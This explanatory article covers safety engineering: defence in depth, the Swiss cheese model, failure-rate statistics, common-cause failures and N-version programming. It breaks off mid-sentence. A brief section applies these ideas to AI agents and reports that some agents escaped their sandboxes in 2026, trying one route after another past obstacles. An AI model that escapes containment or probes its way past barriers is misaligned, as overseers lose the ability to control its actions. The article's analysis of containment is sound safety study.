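# Preventing catastrophic failure: robustness, redundancy and containment in safety-critical fields, and what carries over to autonomous AI

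## What do robustness, redundancy and containment mean?

Robustness, redundancy and containment are three ways of keeping a dangerous system from doing serious harm. Robustness is the ability of a component or a whole system to keep working correctly under stress, error or attack. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a safety function, so that a single failure does not disable it. Containment uses barriers to limit how far harm spreads after something fails or misbehaves. A barrier is any single physical, technical or procedural measure that stands between a hazard and harm, such as a steel wall or a rule that two people must sign a form before a delivery starts. Aviation, nuclear power, biosafety and computer security all use all three, in different proportions, because each field faces some failures that would be unacceptable even once.

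### Catastrophes, accidents and attacks

A failure is catastrophic when the harm is large and hard to reverse. Such failures are usually too rare or too harmful to learn from by trial and error. A kettle maker can sell a new model, see which part burns out and fix it, but the owner of a chlorine store next to a town cannot learn about a major leak that way. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By 1999 the world's nuclear power plants had run for a total of about 8,700 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999). An accident that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years would probably not have appeared in that record (the expected number is 0.087), so the record could not be used to tell whether the true rate was that low or ten times lower.

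Risk analysts distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the likelihood that the source causes actual loss. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of crossing an ocean, where the hazard is the same for any vessel but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. They add that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but cannot reduce it to zero.

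Harm can come from an accident, which nobody intends, or from an attack. An attacker wants to cause the harm or to get something behind the barriers, and chooses the time and route. A saboteur can wait to break a pipe until its backup valve is out of service, while corrosion is no more likely to break the pipe then than at any other time. An attacker who fails can also try again somewhere else. Counting past failures can therefore give the rate of accidents, but no similar count gives the chance that a determined attacker will get through.

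Some cases fall in between. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). They removed these barriers on purpose but did not intend to cause an explosion.

### Where each approach acts

Suppose a factory near some houses stores chlorine gas in a tank. The chlorine is the hazard. A valve at the tank shuts if the pipe leading out of it breaks. People are harmed if the pipe breaks, the valve sticks open and the gas drifts to the houses. The owner can intervene at three points in this sequence.

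Thicker steel in the tank wall and the pipe adds robustness, because a knock that would have split the old pipe now only dents it. A second valve next to the first adds redundancy, because either one can stop the flow. A sealed room around the tank provides containment. It traps gas that has escaped past the steel and the valves, but does nothing to prevent the leak.

These measures cover different failures. If the tank wall splits, neither valve helps, and only the room can contain the leak. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with the reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the core. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) states that independent layers of defence against its sudden failure may not be feasible. Designers rely instead on robustness, through the choice of material, periodic inspection and extra margins of strength.

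### The risk formula

The simplest way to put numbers on the tank is a product of three terms:

**expected harm per year = frequency of the initiating event × probability that every barrier fails × consequence**

The initiating event is whatever starts the path towards harm, here a broken pipe. With figures invented for the purpose, the owner's options look like this:

| Design | Pipe breaks per year | Probability that every valve fails | People harmed per escape | Expected people harmed per year |
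|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin steel, one valve, no room | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Thicker steel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Second valve | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Sealed room | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.005 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.000005 |

Robustness lowers the first term, redundancy the second and containment the third. The match is not exact. A sturdier valve is more robust but lowers the second term, and the room could equally be counted as another barrier that may fail. The hundredfold gain that makes the second valve look like the best option in the table assumes that the two valves fail independently. The gain would be much smaller if both had the same faulty seal.

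Safety engineers do this calculation for real plants using layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of each initiating event by the failure probability of every barrier in its way. An example from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, is a petrol storage tank that a ship fills about 50 times a year (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*). Staff line up the wrong tank about once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. An explosion then requires ignition of the vapour (probability 0.8) and calm weather (0.03). Three barriers could prevent it: a high-level alarm, a level check by a second operator and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten. The product is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or six explosions in a million years.

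The tank can also overfill in other ways. Chambers counts five initiating events, which together give about 22 explosions in a million years, against a target of one in ten million years. To meet the target, the site would need a further barrier that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. One of the five events is a stuck level gauge, and for that event Chambers does not count the alarm as protection, because the alarm relies on the same gauge. The inputs are typical of the studies Chambers has reviewed, but Chambers warns against reusing them elsewhere. Changing any one of an event's inputs by a factor of ten changes the estimated explosion rate for that event by the same factor.

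A deeper weakness of expected harm is that it doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare catastrophes. A plant that kills one person every year and a plant that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years have the same expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick call the definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and plot the list as a curve showing the probability of harm at or above each size. The formula is still useful for comparing two designs of the same tank, but it is a poor guide to whether the risk from the tank is acceptable at all.

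The list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick report a criticism of an American reactor study, that the dangerous scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. They propose adding an "other" category and giving it a probability like the rest, using as evidence that no such scenario has happened yet. That evidence has some weight for a technology with thousands of reactor-years behind it, but it is very weak for one only a few years old, so the probability assigned to "other" is then close to a guess.

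### Defence in depth

Engineers deal with this ignorance through defence in depth, which means using several successive barriers, each meant to work when the one before it fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says its ultimate purpose is to compensate for uncertainty, including a lack of operating experience with new technologies. Wellock (2016), the commission's historian, traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who breached the front line could still be stopped. Its use for reactors has roots in the Manhattan Project, the Second World War programme that built the atomic bomb. A 1957 American government report on reactor accidents argued that even the destruction of a core would not endanger the public unless two further "lines of defense" also failed.

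The IAEA puts prevention ahead of limiting consequences because equipment generally performs worse and less predictably once a plant has left its normal state. Its scheme for nuclear plants has five levels of defence, from sound construction to off-site emergency plans. Under the same approach, the chlorine works would spend on steel first but would still build the containment room.

Several lines of defense help only if they fail separately. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, uses cooling pumps as an example. Having several pumps is redundancy. Giving each pump its own piping and compartment makes them independent. Driving some with electric motors and others with steam is diversity, which means using different designs for the same safety function so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Fires, floods and earthquakes commonly test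 this separation, because a single event can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it.

Independent layers also make reliability easier to measure. Confirming that a single layer fails only once in a million demands would take millions of trials. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands have the same combined failure rate on paper, and a few hundred trials of each are enough to estimate its rate roughly. The IAEA argues that when a nuclear plant has several independent layers, each component needs only moderate reliability, so its failure rate can be observed. With fewer layers, or linked ones, each component has to be so reliable that there is hardly any data on its failures.

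According to the IAEA, having other layers in place does not justify running a plant with one missing, though owners may be tempted to do so. For example, a plant with a sealed room must not run for a month with a broken valve, because the calculation that showed it was safe assumed that both the room and the valve would work.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to a pub in 1987, where John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air accident investigator, later suggested the cheese, and Reason published the now-familiar version in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

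In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defensive layer and each hole is a weakness in it. The layers include machinery, people and procedures. The holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer seldom causes harm by itself. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all.

Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short. Latent conditions, such as an alarm that staff have learned to distrust, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can go unnoticed for years. Reason recommends concentrating on latent conditions because an organisation can find and remove them before anything goes wrong, whereas active failures are hard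 to foresee in detail.

The risk depends heavily on whether the holes in the drawing are unrelated, as most people who look at it assume. Suppose that a fitter has the chlorine tank's second valve out for service on 1% of days, and that someone props open the door of the sealed room on 5% of days. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on 0.05% of days, or about one day in five and a half years. If the fitter props the door open to carry in tools, they coincide on every service day, three or four times a year.

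In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected, in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent and that chance decides when the holes line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health department's research agency, gives a medical example. Three checks should stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong side of a patient: labels on the X-rays, a mark on the skin that surgeon and patient agree on, and a last look at the records in the operating room. In an emergency all three can fail at once, because the technician is in a hurry, the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has never met either of them.

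The objection applies more to the drawing than to Reason's own ideas. His latent conditions can open holes in several slices at once, since one decision to cut staff weakens every check that needs staff. An earlier version of his diagram had a separate arrow from management decisions to the state of the barriers, but the Swiss cheese version that became popular left it out. Reason said that he never meant the cheese drawing as a scientific model that an experiment could refute.

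Even professionals interpret the Swiss cheese model differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people in health care quality who called themselves familiar with the model. When asked how to make a system safer in the model's terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers are right. The model describes accidents, and Perneger observes that it draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Defence in depth can also apply to security threats, as Drouin writes, but an attacker looks for the place where the holes already line up, or makes a new one.

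### AI agents and sandboxes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep code from affecting anything outside it. Developers test agents in sandboxes, and in 2026 several agents got out of them.

AI developers have adopted safety engineers' vocabulary because an agent can delete files or send messages before anyone has read its output, whereas a model that only writes text leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The technology also has a short operating record, and defence in depth is meant for that situation. The chlorine works example carries over fairly directly. Training a model to behave well even under pressure or trickery corresponds to the thicker steel, a second system that checks the agent's actions and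 can block them corresponds to the second valve, and the sandbox corresponds to the sealed room.

These concepts carry over least well to autonomous AI where they rely on a distinction between accidents and attacks. Chlorine escapes through whatever gap is already there, but an agent that meets an obstacle can try one route after another until it finds a way through, even if it has no goal of causing harm. Its developers may not have intended this, so for them it is an accident, but the barriers have to withstand something much closer to an attack.

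## How strong can a system be made, and how strong can it be shown to be?

Thicker steel makes the pipe at the chlorine works more robust, but the owner still has to decide how thick is enough and then convince an inspector that it is. Engineers have good methods of doing both for pipes and wings. With complex software, they may well build something extremely reliable but have no practical way to show that it is.

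### Safety margins

Engineers start from the design basis, the set of conditions they build a system to withstand. For the pipe, it might include the highest pressure the pump can produce, the coldest night on record and a knock from a forklift truck. They then make the pipe stronger than the worst of these conditions requires. The extra strength is the safety margin, which engineers often express as a factor of safety, the strength divided by the largest expected load. US rules generally set this factor at 1.5 for an airliner's structure, so a wing has to hold 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service.

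A margin is necessary because loads and strengths both vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the highest pressure in a year averages 10 bar, that pipes of this type burst at 15 bar on average, and that each figure has a standard deviation of 1 bar. If both follow a bell curve, the gap between them averages 5 bar with a standard deviation of 1.4 bar, and the chance that the pressure exceeds the strength in the pipe's first year is about 1 in 5,000. Raising the average strength by a sixth, to 17.5 bar, cuts that chance to about 1 in 17 million. This reduction of about 3,500 times depends on the bell curve being right far out in its tails, where nobody has data. The stronger pipe is safer even if the curve is wrong there, but the second estimate deserves much less trust than the first.

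Steel also makes a margin easy to demonstrate. A pipe that holds 15 bar will hold 10, so a short test at high pressure can replace a long one at ordinary pressure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this reasoning requires an identifiable stress, such as pressure, and continuity, meaning that the system behaves much the same under slightly different conditions. The reasoning can go wrong even in mechanical structures, because reinforcing one part sometimes shifts the strain to another that wasn't designed to take it.

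### The one-in-a-billion target

US civil aviation rules require that a "catastrophic" failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attaches figures to these words in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which requires failures with worse effects to be rarer.

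| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less |

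The last figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave systems an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that all hazards together stayed under this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

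The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time. The FAA adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated rate that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one in ten chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years. If each aircraft actually had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet over the same period would be about ten.

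Engineers calculate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the failure rates of parts, which they can observe, because no manufacturer observes so low a rate directly. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, and the first can go unnoticed. If inspections keep the chance that this hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000, the second part can fail as often as once in a million hours, because multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. As with the two chlorine valves, this works only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

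### Why software has no simple margin

The same calculation does not work for software, because software does not wear out. Its faults are design errors, and Butler and Finelli (1993) note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that they are present from the start and stay until somebody removes them. A program with such a fault still appears to fail at random, because its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger the fault.

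Suppose that the valve at the chlorine works has a computer controller that fails only if an operator presses "reset" in the same hundredth of a second that a sensor message arrives. Testing the controller at twice the normal pressure would not reveal this fault, nor would increasing any other load, and making the controller 50% stronger would not prevent it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas an overloaded beam fails from too much of something that an engineer can measure. They also reject building the same functions in hardware as a solution, because equally complex hardware can contain design errors too, and the usual reliability figures for hardware leave those out.

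The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, connected systems may be impossible, because nobody can list all their possible states. It allows manufacturers to rely instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing designs and checking code, with more rigour where an error would do more harm. This process probably removes many faults, but it does not provide an estimate of how often the system will fail.

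### What failure-free testing can show

One could still test the software as a black box, running it for a long time and counting failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short derivation shows how strong that evidence of reliability would be.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run unlikely, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

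**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. The paper advised using it for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 operations are too few to show that.

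*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several of these 95% bounds compounds their pessimism. If three separate barriers each pass 300 tests, each has a bound of 1 in 100. The product is one in a million, which is more cautious than the 95% label suggests.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ hours without a failure, which is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 340 years. If one failure occurs along the way, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the failure was bad luck and the system does meet the target. Even 30 years in service would not provide enough hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in that time, and if none of them failed, that would only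 show a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This limit is thirty times the target that the aircraft had to meet before they carried passengers.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar result for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see one failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
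|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not avoid the need for impractically long tests. "Reliability growth models" use the time between successive failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

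Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down in this way. Debugging finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults cause failures less and less often, and removing each one improves the program less. They cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and it takes a long run without failure to be confident that it has not.

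Their own calculation is Bayesian, so it starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If the observer starts with no view, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. This claim is weaker than the rule-of-three bound, but the test it requires is still impractically long. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but someone would have to justify them. A good record with the same development method gives only limited assurance. After ten successful projects out of ten, an observer who began with no view should give the eleventh an 11/12 probability of success. That leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target, which is too high for a method meant to prevent catastrophes.

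Butler and Finelli argue that having several versions of a program vote gets around the testing problem only if the versions can be assumed to fail independently. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, and the system handled one input a second, the vote would go wrong about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. To find out where in that range it falls, a tester would have to look for occasions when two versions fail together. These have to be about as rare as failures of the whole system, so testing for them is about as hard as testing the whole system.

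Some systems can be tested in far less time, because the required testing depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a day, and can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. Flight controls already take ten inputs a second or more in operation, so testing them at that rate saves no time. An AI model's possible inputs are far more varied, so it is no easier to test.

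Highly reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could know software was this reliable before long use. They criticize the aviation practice of requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying software by other means because nobody can demonstrate it. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time did this by ruling out assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 test demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible. Separate safety equipment then has to provide any reliability needed beyond that.

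Engineers still disagree about what follows from the 1993 argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some practitioners they respect reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think such figures encourage self-delusion. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend existing practice, on the grounds that nobody could do better. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which practices are good enough requires asking how often the resulting systems fail, which is a question about probability. Their position seems stronger, since declining to state a failure rate does not lower it. They also say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. It is then uncertain whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

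### Formal verification and seL4

Testing only samples a program's behaviour. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that the program does what a precise specification says for every possible input. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the program has no faults of the kind the proof covers, but the proof does not give a failure rate.

The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls other programs' access to memory and the processor, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein at NICTA, an Australian research centre, published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched an abstract specification of its behaviour. The proof rules out whole classes of common faults, such as crashes and writing past the end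 of a block of memory. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20 and ran to some 200,000 lines of proof script. Roughly 11 of those 20 person-years went on seL4 itself, and the rest went on tools and methods that others could reuse. If the seL4-specific effort rose only in proportion to code size, a proof for a system of ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years.

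The seL4 team also kept the kernel small and wrote it with the proof in mind. NASA researchers had earlier recommended designing systems this way. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that formal verification is manageable only for systems designed to suit it. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, accepted less flexibility by choosing techniques that mathematics can describe completely over more powerful ones that engineers can only simulate and test.

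The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler that turns C into machine code, about 600 lines of hand-written assembly, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the machine code for one type of processor, which removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program infer the contents of memory it had no permission to read. A proof about a kernel cannot rule out such a leak if its model of the processor omits the timing effects that carry the information.

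A proof also assumes that the specification is right. A kernel can match its specification exactly and still do something its users would never have wanted, if the specification permits it. Nor does the proof cover the programs that run on the kernel. Littlewood and Strigini had raised this objection to proofs in general, arguing that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ from that description. Bridge designers have the same problem and add a safety margin, but software has no obvious quantity to increase. In 1993 the two thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems yet existed. seL4 comes close to being one. How much confidence a proof deserves is still partly guesswork, since, as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, nobody was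 collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### Conditions outside the design basis

Margins, tests and proofs all apply to specified conditions. A claim about a wing assumes certain gusts, and a test result applies to the mix of inputs that the tester chose. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers cannot predict a program's failure rate in one setting from its rate in another. A system's margin may let it cope with conditions outside its design basis, but engineers cannot show by calculation that it will.

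The rule of three also shows why choosing the design basis is difficult. Suppose no flood has topped a town's wall in 100 years of records. If the years are independent, the record alone rules out only rates above 3% a year, or one such flood in about 33 years. To protect against a once-in-10,000-years flood, engineers have to extrapolate from smaller floods or look for traces of ancient ones. Their estimates can be badly wrong, as they were at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami was far higher than the design allowed for. A higher wall stops larger floods but costs more, and a flood that would top it is always possible.

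These calculations usually leave out deliberate attack. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider external events such as gusts, ice, lightning and bird strikes, but it explicitly excludes sabotage.

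## How much safety does a backup add when failures are linked?

When engineers can't make a component reliable enough, or can't prove that it is, they usually add another one that does the same job. A second unit nearly always helps, but often much less than you would expect from multiplying the failure probabilities.

### Duplication, voting and standby

Simple duplication means running two units when either one is enough, like the two valves at the chlorine works. Suppose that each valve fails to shut with probability q on a demand, meaning an occasion when the owner needs it to work. If the failures are independent, the pair fails with probability

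**q × q = q²**

and n valves all fail with probability qⁿ.

Duplication protects against only one kind of error. Suppose a gas detector signals the valves to shut. It can miss a leak, or it can raise a false alarm and shut down the plant unnecessarily. Adding a second detector and letting either one shut the valves makes missed leaks much rarer but false shutdowns about twice as common. Requiring both detectors to agree has the opposite effect.

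Two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors. The valves shut when at least two of three detectors report gas, so the system misses a leak if exactly two detectors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

**3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³**

The same formula gives the chance of a false shutdown if q stands for the chance of a false alarm. In this invented example, each detector misses one leak in 100 and raises a false alarm on one leak-free day in 100:

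| Arrangement | Chance of missing a leak | Chance of a false shutdown per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two, either can shut the valves | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Three, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Voting reduces false alarms, but it misses three times as many leaks as a pair in which either detector can raise the alarm. It also improves on a single detector only if each detector is right more often than wrong, so if q is above 0.5, three voting detectors do worse than one.

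A redundant system's failure rate depends heavily on how many of its units must work. In an example from Auburn University, four units each work 95% of the time. The system fails about six times in a million if one working unit is enough, and about 480 times in a million if two must work.

A standby backup stays off until the main unit fails, which saves it from wear. Take two pumps that fail at a constant rate λ while running, and assume that the backup cannot fail while idle and always starts. The chance of losing both within a time t is

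**1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt)**

For small λt, the standby pair's probability of failure is about (λt)²/2, half that of two pumps running side by side. If λt is 0.1, the standby pair fails with probability 0.0047 and the running pair with probability 0.0091. But if the switch fails to start the backup one time in 20, the standby figure rises to 0.0092 and the advantage disappears. An idle backup can also seize up without anyone noticing, so its owner has to test it regularly.

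### The beta factor

All of these formulas assume independent failures. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components or barriers from one shared cause, such as a bad batch of seals, or the flood that disabled most of Fukushima Daiichi's emergency generators in 2011. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for such causes. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures also disables its backups, and that the remaining failures strike one unit at a time. A set of n identical units, any one of which is enough, then fails with a probability of about

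**((1 − β) × q)ⁿ + β × q**

For two valves with q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the chance that both fail separately is 0.009² = 0.000081. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent.

| Number of valves | Independent failures | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00108 |
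| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00100 |

With β at 0.1, a second valve makes failure about nine times less likely, but a third adds little further protection. Under this model, identical backups can reduce the failure probability of a single unit by at most a factor of 1/β, which here is ten, however many are added. The owner of a two-valve system therefore gains more from improving the valves or removing shared causes of failure than from buying a third valve. Halving q lowers the pair's failure probability to about 0.0005, and halving β lowers it to about 0.0006.

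The model crudely assumes that every shared cause disables every unit. Real shared causes often leave some units working, so the model can be too pessimistic about large groups. The "alpha-factor" model instead estimates separately how often failures involve one unit, two units, three units and so on, but it requires much more data.

### Linked failures in nuclear plants

Common-cause failures are too rare to estimate their rate from a single plant's data, so in 1994 several countries set up the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) to pool their records. Its nine current members operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,197 events in which a shared cause impaired two or more components.

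This count includes components that had only deteriorated or begun to fail. In 267 of the events, at least two components in a group failed completely but others did not. In 173, the whole group failed.

A group of similar components, such as one reactor's cooling pumps, has an event of any severity about once in 100 years and fails completely about once in 1,200 years. But a plant has many groups, and one with 30, all at the average rate, would completely lose a group about every 40 years. Emergency diesel generators do worse than average, with 36 complete losses in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 200 years per group.

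The pooled records changed engineers' view of these failures by showing that complete losses came mainly from human action in designing or operating the equipment, rather than from manufacturing defects. If one fitter follows the same wrong instruction when servicing both chlorine valves, both may stick. Chatri and colleagues examined 142 events with signs of a poor safety culture and found that staff actions and inadequate procedures had caused about 77% of them. They suggest assigning different people to test and maintain different units. This costs far less than adding a third pump and, under the beta-factor model, may well add more safety.

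The records are less useful for calculating β. Plants differ in design, maintenance and reporting rules, and Chatri and colleagues found that some of the data sets mix groups with significantly different failure rates. An engineer has to decide which records apply to a given plant, so any value of β is partly a judgement. Most of the pair's failure probability is proportional to β, so if the true β is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the pair fails almost twice as often as calculated.

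Only 10 of the ICDE events involved digital control systems, but five of those were complete failures, compared with 8% of events overall. Ten events in 59 group-years are too few to give a reliable rate, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. According to the IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), engineers used to assume that common-cause failures in older analogue equipment came from slow processes such as corrosion. Corroded parts rarely all fail at once, so staff have a chance to find and replace them.

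Software removes that delay. The IAEA describes two conditions for a common-cause failure. Several components must contain the same fault, and some event must trigger it in all of them before anyone can intervene. Identical copies of a program meet the first condition, and they are likely to meet the second if they also receive the same sensor readings.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy is N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter adopts the majority answer. Some advocates hoped that this would reduce the need for testing, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Those hopes depended on the versions failing independently.

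John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, to each write a program that would read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor, as part of a simplified missile-defence system. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so the researchers could correct them beforehand.

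Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for an input was wrong.

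Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect joint failures on about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

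Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on the same test about twice, but this happened 325 times.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Even the most experienced real-time programmer shared several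 faults with others.

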